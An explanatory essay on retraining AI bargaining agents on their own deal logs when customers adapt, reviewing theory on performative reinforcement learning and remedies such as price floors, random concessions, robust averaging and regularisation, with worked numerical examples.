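For larger problems, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and if training includes a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty makes up for the missing curvature in the reward. Its weight has to exceed

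12*S*√*S* (2εᵣ + 5*S*εₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here *S* is the number of states, εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions, and γ is now the discount factor for later rewards.

The theorem requires a large penalty even for a tiny problem. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the penalty's weight must be above about 197,000. If rewards are around 1, a penalty that size would far outweigh them, and training would do little except push the policy to spread its choices evenly. The theorem covers the worst case, so a much smaller penalty may work in practice. But the theorem offers little assurance about an agent that has to respond sensibly to what customers write.

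The shop sees people's new behaviour only through the agent it deployed, so each retraining is an offline reinforcement learning problem. When the log is limited, Mandal and colleagues therefore also assume enough overlap between the old agent's behaviour and what the next best policy would do. The shop now has to solve the coverage problem in every round.

A chat can also take too many forms to list as separate states. Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, describe states by a set of features, so their guarantee depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. They too need a coverage condition when data are limited.

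*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining whole policies when the environment adapts gradually. It assumes that the environment depends only moderately on its own past, so it would eventually settle if the firm kept deploying the same policy. Under this assumption, retraining converges if the penalty is large enough. In the paper's simulation, one agent guided a figure around a grid while a second agent overrode some of its moves and adjusted gradually. Retraining every round settled more slowly than waiting and combining data from several rounds.

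### Smooth responses

All these convergence results assume that a small change in the agent causes only a small change in what people do. But people often act on thresholds. A shopper might try a posted trick until it fails twice and then give it up for good. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the example of Wisconsin schools, which gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumped at that cutoff.

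Suppose people push at 20 when the agent's firmness is below 12, and at 4 when it is 12 or higher. If the first agent is soft, retraining raises firmness to 20, then lowers it to 4, and keeps alternating between the two. No level of firmness is stable under retraining. A constant firmness of 12 would cost the seller 120, while alternating between 20 and 4 costs 312 on average.

A stable point exists whenever the response is continuous, according to an argument from the 1950s that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. If you draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil, it must touch the square's diagonal somewhere. At that point, the response matches the model's prediction. When *b* is −1.2, there is a stable point at a firmness of about 4.5, but retraining keeps jumping over it. A threshold in the response puts a gap in the line, so there may be no stable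 point at all.

Shoppers' response to a bargaining agent could be smoother when averaged over a crowd. If each of a thousand shoppers gives up at a different level of firmness, total pushing falls gradually as the agent becomes firmer. But shoppers who follow the same guide will probably change tactics at the same time, making the total change more suddenly. The response may therefore be smoothest when exploitation is rare and most abrupt when it is organised.

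Farina and Perdomo avoid the need for smoothness by letting the firm randomise among several models. They prove that if a no-regret algorithm produces a series of models and the loss is convex in the models' parameters, an even mixture of the models becomes stable however people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the combined data from all of them.

In the threshold example, the shop could choose at random between two agents, using one with a firmness of 12 half the time and one slightly below 12 the other half. People would push at 4 against the first and 20 against the second, an average of 12, which is also the best single firmness for the combined log. This mixture is stable but costs 216, compared with 120 for always staying at 12. A no-regret seller had the same problem with the customer who refused to pay more than £65.

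*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) finds that even this weak kind of stability can be impossible for whole policies to reach. The usual smoothness assumption is hard to verify and can fail when the other side plays its best response. Without that assumption, a mixture of policies can still reach local stability, which weights each situation by how often the deployed policies encounter it. But Mandal gives a case where every mixture does worse, by a fixed margin, than some quite different policy would have done against the same responses.

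A bargaining agent might get stuck like this if it ended every chat at the first low bid. Small changes to its usual replies would bring no improvement, because it would never reach the third or fourth turn, where a compromise might have closed the sale. Its log would look settled because it contained no longer negotiations.

### Losses with enough curvature

To guarantee that a simple bargaining agent settles, the theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex as well as people's responses to be smooth. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can oscillate forever, however weakly people respond to changes in the agent.

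The shop with the £100 item has this problem. Its average earnings when a customer threatens to leave change linearly with how often it holds its price, so the best policy on the log switches from always conceding to always holding once more than half of the threats are bluffs.

Suppose bluffs make up 51% of threats when the agent concedes and 49% when it holds. This small change in people's behaviour makes the agent reverse its policy every time it is retrained. When it concedes, holding looks worth £20.40, so it learns to hold. Holding then earns only £19.60, so it learns to concede again, assuming the shop knows that a concession would still earn £20.

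The swings barely change the shop's average earnings from a threat, so a firm that judged stability by its profits would hardly notice them. They matter much more to honest buyers who can't pay £100, who get the item for £80 under one version of the agent and leave with nothing under the next.

### One population

The firmness model uses one formula for everybody, but a shop's customers may respond in opposite ways. Suppose half push harder against a firm agent, with *b* at 0.25, and half give up, with *b* at −0.25. Average pushing is then 10 at every level of firmness, so the agent settles at 10 after a single retraining. Total pushing in the log never changes, so it would look as if nobody had reacted, although half the customers now push at 12.5 and the other half at 7.5.

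If the people who give up eventually stop coming to the shop, only the persistent half remain. Average pushing then rises to 12.5, and further retraining raises the agent's firmness from 10 to 13.3. The change in who comes to the shop starts this rise, and no individual pushes harder until the agent becomes firmer.

The shop's situation also changes for reasons unrelated to its agent, such as a rival's sale or a fall in incomes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied retraining with the same structure as the firmness model, where each new model combines a fixed part with feedback from the last one. If the fixed part or the feedback keeps changing, there may be no single stable point. Retraining may still gradually erase the effect of the first agent's firmness, so two shops that started with different agents could end up with agents whose firmness changes in step but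 never settles.

### Enough data and enough releases

The exact paths in the table also assume that the shop can measure pushing perfectly. With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable point and stays close, and their condition on sensitivity is twice as strict. The amount of data required grows very quickly with the number of features in each record. With ten features, halving the permitted error multiplies that amount by 1,024. A bargaining conversation has far more than ten features unless someone reduces it to a short summary.

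Real logs may be small. Nibble's 25,000 negotiations a month, for example, average fewer than 125 per seller. A seller that retrained every month on only its own chats would have little evidence about any particular trick. Pooling the sellers' logs would provide more data but also mix customers who may respond differently.

Errors also carry over from one round to the next. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) show in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* that the uncertainty after each retraining includes uncertainty from all the earlier ones. In the firmness model, small random errors add up to a variance of 1/(1 − *b*²) times that of a single error. The total variance is 7% larger than a single error's when *b* is 0.25 or −0.25, but more than five times as large when *b* is −0.9, so noise could keep an agent moving noticeably when it ought to settle.

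The number of releases may be a tighter limit than the number of chats. In a second paper from 2026, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture using a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters. When the firm needs high accuracy, no method can do much better in hard cases.

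That is practical for a shop adjusting a few settings. A language model with billions of weights would need billions of releases, and it wouldn't satisfy the convex loss assumption anyway. A firm could retrain only a small part of the agent, such as the rule that sets its offers, and leave the language model unchanged. The guarantees would then be easier to apply, but only to that part.

### Evidence on the complete cycle

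No published study appears to have deployed a bargaining agent with people, retrained it on its own deals, released the new version to the same population and repeated this at least once more. No one seems to have fully simulated this cycle either, with simulated customers who adapt to each new version of the agent.

Existing studies cover parts of this question. Jiang and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with a buyer that never adapted. In Project Vend, people adapted, but nobody retrained the agent.

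The closest simulation is probably the ByteDance project by Wang and colleagues, who trained both sides of a conversation at once. They describe this as unstable because each model's partner keeps changing. To steady the training, they sometimes paired a model with an older version of its partner and updated the two sides at different rates.

In the game Deal or No Deal, the larger pair of models reached agreement in 97.4% of negotiations with each other, so two sides that keep adapting can avoid deadlock, at least with these precautions. By contrast, a smaller model trained against a fixed partner learned to exploit that partner's habits. It reached agreement with that partner 86.5% of the time, but two copies using the same approach on each other did so only 17.9% of the time.

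Wang and colleagues write that joint training avoids this collapse, but their figures support a weaker claim. Agreement for the larger jointly trained models still fell from 97.4% to about 71% when each negotiated with a copy of itself. The experiment also omits important parts of the cycle, since the models trained on fresh simulated conversations rather than stored logs from a deployed agent, and no human took part. In the car-sales task, the customer model was rewarded for behaving realistically, not for getting a better deal, so it had no direct incentive to look for weaknesses in the seller.

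Simulating customers with language models could also make the response look weaker than it is. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a test in which two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 episodes and could see earlier ones. Their results mostly didn't improve between the first five episodes and the last five. Retraining would probably settle quickly against customers like these, but only because they hardly learn. Newer models may adapt better, and people who share tips certainly could.

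The experiments with people don't even show whether *b* is positive or negative for a typical shop. Tough agents made some people more willing to deceive, which suggests that *b* is positive, but other people gave in or walked away.

A firm could estimate *b* from its own history. In Hardt's model, two retrainings are enough, because *b* is the second change in the agent divided by the first. If firmness went from 0 to 10 and then to 12.5, *b* is 2.5/10, or 0.25. The calculation fails if customers or market conditions changed for other reasons between retrainings. The firm would also first need a reliable measure of firmness, such as the agent's concessions to a fixed script of bids. No firm appears to have published such an estimate for a bargaining agent.

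## Ways to retrain without learning the wrong lesson

A firm could stop the cycle by making any one of the five premises false. It can choose a better reward, limit what the agent can give away, improve the log, change the retraining rule, or test each new version on people who try to beat it. No firm appears to have published a trial of these remedies on a bargaining agent that it retrains. The evidence comes mostly from theory, simulations and cases without retraining.

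### Limits outside the model

Fixed limits make the first premise less likely to hold, because they leave exploiters little to gain. The language model proposes a price, and ordinary software blocks any price below a floor and any discount code the shop never issued. Customers can't talk their way past this check, because it only compares numbers. The check also keeps the largest losses out of the deal log, so retraining on the log is less likely to make the next version firmer.

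The British shop's chatbot offered a code for 80% off, but the code failed at the checkout. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper Claudius no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make each purchase. A second AI model is a poor substitute for such limits, since Claudius's AI manager helped less than compulsory checks did. A firm can also take a decision away from the agent. BMW Toronto did this with buy-back offers, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026).

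The limits have to cover promises as well as prices, because a firm can owe damages for what its agent says, as Air Canada did.

A price floor doesn't prevent exploitation above it. If a mattress is listed at £940 with a floor of £850, an exploiter can still get up to £90 off. Raising the floor to £900 cuts that to £40, but the shop has then hardened its agent by hand, and a shopper who has only £860 leaves without a mattress.

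A moderate limit can still stabilize the retraining cycle. Suppose a limit in the firmness model halves what people extract by pushing. Retraining then sets firmness at half the intensity of pushing instead of the full intensity. When *b* is 1.2, so that people push much harder against a firmer agent, firmness rises through 5, 8 and 9.8 and settles at 12.5, whereas without the limit it climbed to the cap of 24. The final cost of lost deals falls from 288 to 78.

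A shop can also limit retraining itself. It could refuse to release any version that concedes less than a set amount to a fixed script of honest bids. In the firmness model with *b* at 0.25, this would work like a maximum firmness, and retraining would push the agent up to that maximum and stop there. The best maximum is 8, but anything from 3 to 13 gives the seller a lower loss than unlimited retraining. The shop therefore doesn't need to know the best level precisely, but it does need to know that people push back.

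### Failed deals and random concessions

The second premise is that losses to exploiters appear in the log as a reason to concede less. If conceding less really is more profitable, a company can't change that, but it can keep its agent from learning to concede less by mistake. The easiest step is to log each chat when it opens instead of when an order arrives, and to wait a few days before scoring it in case the buyer comes back. Failed deals then stay in the log, and a sale made a day later counts as a success.

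Even a complete log has no data on replies the agent no longer gives, which is the coverage problem. The usual solution is for the agent to keep trying those replies occasionally. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) do this after every retraining by adding a small constant *c* to the new policy's planned frequency for each action in each situation, so that no action disappears. With *S* situations and *A* actions, this can move the policy away from its target by up to *c*√(*SA*). A larger *c* therefore gives better data but a worse policy in the meantime.

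Suppose 70% of buyers who threaten to leave the shop with the £100 item are bluffing, so holding the price earns £28 per threat and conceding earns £20. If the agent gets 1,000 threats a month and concedes to a random 5% of them, the shop gives up £8 on each of 50 threats. It loses £400 a month, or 1.4% of what it would earn by always holding.

In return, the shop finds out when conceding becomes the better choice. If the share of bluffs falls to 30%, an agent that always holds earns £8,000 a month less than one that always concedes, or £8 less per threat. Fifty concessions are enough to detect a difference of that size. If each earns either £20 or nothing, their average has a standard error of at most £1.41. Conceding to only 1% of threats would cost £80 a month, but the standard error could then be as high as £3.16.

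Random tests can also work for an agent that normally concedes, which has to hold its price sometimes to learn what holding earns. If 30% of buyers are bluffing, 50 random refusals a month would lose 35 honest buyers, so the shop would get much of its information by turning away honest buyers.

The main risk is that people discover the random concessions. If the agent randomly decides whether to concede in every new chat, a shopper who opens 14 chats has a better than even chance of getting the lower price, and a shopper's own AI agent could open them in minutes. This would also distort the data. A bluffer who would have paid £100 might leave a log of 13 refusals that failed and one concession that led to a sale at £80, which would make conceding look much better than it is.

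The shop can prevent most of this by making one random draw per customer and product, then giving the same answer in every chat for a month. People could still open new accounts, and two honest shoppers would pay different prices purely by luck. There seem to be no published figures on how much random concessions cost when a real bargaining agent makes them, or on how quickly customers discover them.

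### Marking exploitative chats

To make the third premise false, a firm has to stop exploiters from worsening the terms for everyone else. Staff or a classifier could mark the exploitative chats, and the firm could then remove them from the training data or give them less weight.

Suppose 60% of threats at the £100 shop are now bluffs, all from people following a posted guide. An agent trained on the full log learns to hold. If the shop removes half the bluffs from the log, only 30 remain for every 40 honest threats. Holding then appears to earn about £17, less than the £20 from conceding, and the agent learns to concede. Counting every bluff at half weight would have the same effect.

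Honest buyers get their £80 price back, but so do the bluffers, because they still use the shop after their deals are removed from the log. The shop now earns £20 per threat instead of the £24 it would get by holding its price. Unless it can also recognise the guide's followers during the chat and refuse them, cleaning the log means choosing to give up that £4 so that honest customers pay less.

Marking also depends on telling exploitation from hard bargaining. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reviews research on people who change what they show an algorithm to get a better result, and lists this distinction as a key difficulty. A student who changes schools only to improve a class ranking is gaming an admissions system, while one who studies harder in response to the same incentive becomes a better candidate. Researchers who aim only for robustness assume everyone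 is gaming the system, so they try to suppress both responses.

Similarly, a shopper who finds a real quote from a rival shop gives the seller a good reason to lower its price, while one who forges a quote does not. Both have adapted to an agent that responds to quotes, and their chats may be identical. Podimata notes that in the standard models, the decision-maker can't infer what people were like before from what they report, even if it knows what they want and how much effort or money each change takes.

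Mistakes in marking can teach an agent to hold when it should concede. Suppose only 40 of 100 threats are bluffs, so the shop should concede. The classifier marks half of the honest threats but only a tenth of the bluffs, because honest buyers tend to be blunt and bluffers have learned to be polite. After the shop removes the marked threats, the log has 36 bluffs and 30 honest threats. Holding now appears to earn almost £22, although it really earns £16, so the agent learns to hold. It would be safer to mark only what someone can check, such as a forged document or an invented discount code, and not to mark persistence.

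### Retraining on partly corrupted data

Another approach tries to limit the influence of bad records without identifying who produced them. Pollatos and colleagues study repeated retraining when someone can corrupt a fraction ε of the data, giving those records any false reward and any false next situation. A single extreme record can shift an ordinary average by any amount.

Their method replaces the average in the main step of training. For each quantity, it finds the median, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to it and averages those. For example, suppose five sales records show margins of £38, £40, £40, £42 and −£500, and the last is fake. The plain average is −£68. With ε set to 1/5, the method drops the fake record and gets £40.

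Pollatos and colleagues prove that retraining with this method ends up close to a stable policy. The part of the remaining error that depends on corruption grows in proportion to √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupt data, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% would halve that part of the error. The proof assumes that less than half of the data is corrupt, and that the earlier conditions of smooth responses and a strong enough penalty still hold.

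The method was tested on a simulated agent that moved around an 8 × 8 grid, with no customers or language involved. With 1% of the data corrupted, larger false rewards caused larger swings under ordinary averaging but had almost no effect on the robust version. Both versions got worse when the corrupted share rose from 0.5% to 10%.

This would be a good defence against fake records, such as those from a program that tries to teach the agent to be generous by opening thousands of chats and refusing every offer. It would work less well against exploitation. A shopper who got £10 off by repeating a bid leaves a true record with an ordinary margin, so the record doesn't stand out.

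Trimming can even remove the records of honest buyers. Suppose the £100 shop concedes by offering £85, which earns £25, and 60% of threats are bluffs. Out of 50 refusals, 30 earned £40 and 20 earned nothing, an average of £24, so conceding is slightly better. The median is £40, so if the shop trims the tenth of the records furthest from the median, it drops five of the failures, all of them honest buyers who left. Refusing now appears to earn £26.67, so the agent learns to refuse. This is a smaller version of the mistake of training only on closed deals.

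### A penalty that moves the resting point

Even with a perfect log, plain retraining tends to settle at a stable point instead of the performative optimum. The fifth premise depends on the difference between the two. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for retraining whole policies all aim for a stable policy, and proposes one that aims for the optimum.

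A simpler remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss so that training prefers some models over others. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show how this can close the gap. Their model predicts a single number, θ, and pays half the squared error. Deploying it changes the data to have an average of μ₀ + μθ and a spread of σ₀ + σθ. If only the average moves, plain retraining finds the optimum. If the spread grows as well, the loss at the stable point exceeds the best possible loss by a fraction

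σ² / (1 − μ)²

With σ and μ both at 0.5, this fraction is 1, so retraining settles at twice the best possible loss. It goes wrong because it treats the spread as fixed, when a smaller θ would have made the data more predictable. Adding a penalty of λθ²/2 corrects this if

λ = σ(μ₀σ + (1 − μ)σ₀) / (μ₀(1 − μ) − σ₀σ)

For instance, if μ₀ is 2 and σ₀ is 1, the right λ is 1.5. Retraining then settles at 1 instead of 4, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 2.25. But the formula uses four numbers that describe how people react, and Kabra and Patel acknowledge that a firm couldn't use it without good estimates of them.

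In the firmness model, the corresponding penalty is λ*t*²/2, which discourages firmness during training. When *b* is 0.25, a λ of 0.5 makes the agent settle at the best firmness, 8. The same penalty does harm when *b* is −0.25, because the agent was already too soft. The shop would then need a negative penalty, in effect a bonus for firmness.

*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) found the same pattern in linear regression. When data are plentiful, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of people's reaction, and it can be negative if they react against the existing trend. A firm with a rough idea of that strength could therefore choose a penalty in advance. The penalty removes all the damage only when the features are unrelated and people react equally to each.

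Cyffers and colleagues also judge the final model on people who haven't reacted to any model, so their best penalty isn't generally the one that leads to the performative optimum. For a shop, this is closer to measuring how well the agent suits shoppers who still bargain as they did before it arrived. That may be a better standard for anyone concerned about honest customers, though it isn't the one that maximises profit.

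A large enough penalty can stop runaway retraining, as Hardt proves for models like this one, but it may stop at a poor level of firmness. With *b* at 1.2 and λ at 1.4, firmness settles at 8.3, where the seller's loss is 348, compared with 288 at the cap. Customers do much better, since their loss from lost deals is 35 instead of 288. The seller's best choice in this case is to keep the original soft agent, but no finite penalty makes retraining settle on it.

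### Slower and mixed updates

A firm can also retrain more cautiously, for example by moving only halfway to the new policy each time or by training on the last two logs together. The table compares these two methods with plain retraining and with a penalty of 0.5 in the firmness model. Halfway moves and mixed logs end at the same loss, so they share a column.

| People's response, *b* | Loss with plain retraining | With a penalty of 0.5 | With halfway moves or mixed logs | Best fixed firmness |
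|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 231 | 224 | 231 | 224 |
| −0.25 | 160 | 173 | 160 | 155 |
| 1.2 | 288 | 288 | 288 | 240 |
| −1.2 | 145 on average | 120 | 99 | 35 |

Caution helps only in the last row, where plain retraining swings between extremes. It doesn't change where an agent settles, so it can't bring a settled agent closer to the optimum. When *b* is 1.2, moving halfway only delays the climb to the cap.

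Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on an equal mixture of the last two logs can converge in cases where retraining on the latest log alone might not. In their version of the theory, retraining on the latest log is sure to converge only if a measure of people's sensitivity is below 1. The mixture raises that limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155). They also prove results for averages over more logs, but using two gives the best guarantee.

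If people take time to adapt, the firm can leave each version in place for several rounds before retraining. Rank and colleagues combine the data from all those rounds but give more weight to the recent ones. In their main simulations, they waited three rounds and drew 1.1 times as many examples from each round as from the one before, so the rounds supplied about 30%, 33% and 37% of the examples. Other settings worked about as well. A shop that waits leaves a real weakness unfixed for longer.

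Keeping every old log goes too far, because early errors can then take longer to fade. Hardt analyses language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. Suppose a tenth of each new batch is real text and the rest comes from the latest model. If each round trains only on the new batch, about 12% of the first model's error remains after 20 rounds. If each round trains on all the batches so far, all of equal size, about 77% remains. A shop that never discards its old chats could likewise keep training its agent on tricks that nobody uses any more.

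### Testing against people who adapt

The fourth premise is about how people respond to a tougher agent. Testing can't stop them from finding new tactics, but it can reveal some of those tactics before they fill the deal log. The tests have to let counterparts try repeatedly, remember what worked and gain from a better price. Testing against a fixed set of old tactics shows only whether the new version resists those.

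Simulated customers cost little to run, and a firm could train them to get the lowest price they can. But they may not do what people would, such as walk out on a stubborn agent, and they may hardly learn from one negotiation to the next. A simulated customer that does learn may find odd phrases that fool the model but that no shopper would type. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it set up a real shop. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well simulated customers predict how real ones adapt to a bargaining agent.

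Human testers can lose interest. Anthropic turned to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom partly because its own staff were getting tired of testing Claudius. Paying testers a share of every discount they win would give them a reason to continue and make their motives more like a shopper's.

The firm needs many testers to find rare tricks. If one person in a hundred would find a particular trick, 100 testers have a 63% chance of finding it and 300 have a 95% chance. The firm should also let testers share tips, because once one person finds a trick and publishes a guide, many others can use it.

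Finding a trick doesn't show how many customers will use it, so the firm would also want to estimate *b*. It could assign testers to agents of different firmness and compare how hard the testers push. Suppose *b* is 0.25 and the intensity of pushing varies between people with a standard deviation of 5. The firm would need about 800 testers per group to detect the difference between firmness levels of 8 and 10 at two standard errors, but only about 18 per group to detect the difference between 0 and 13.3. It would therefore learn much more from testing two very different agents than from comparing the current version with a slightly adjusted one.

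### Whom each remedy protects

Trimming unusual records and paying testers to win discounts protect only the firm. A price floor mainly protects the firm, but it also helps honest customers indirectly by removing a reason to make the agent tougher. If the firm sets the floor too high, it hurts those customers.

Keeping failed deals in the training data protects honest customers to the extent that losing them costs the firm money. Random concessions help the few customers who receive them, and help the rest if the firm learns from those concessions that it has become too tough. A penalty that leads to the seller's optimum helps customers when people push back against firmness. When people tend to give up instead, the optimum is firmer than the stable point and turns more customers away.

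Two remedies protect honest customers even when that costs the firm money. The firm can remove exploitative chats from the log, provided they are labeled accurately. It can also bar any new version from conceding less than the previous one to a fixed script of honest bids. The firm doesn't need to work out which customers are honest to apply this rule.
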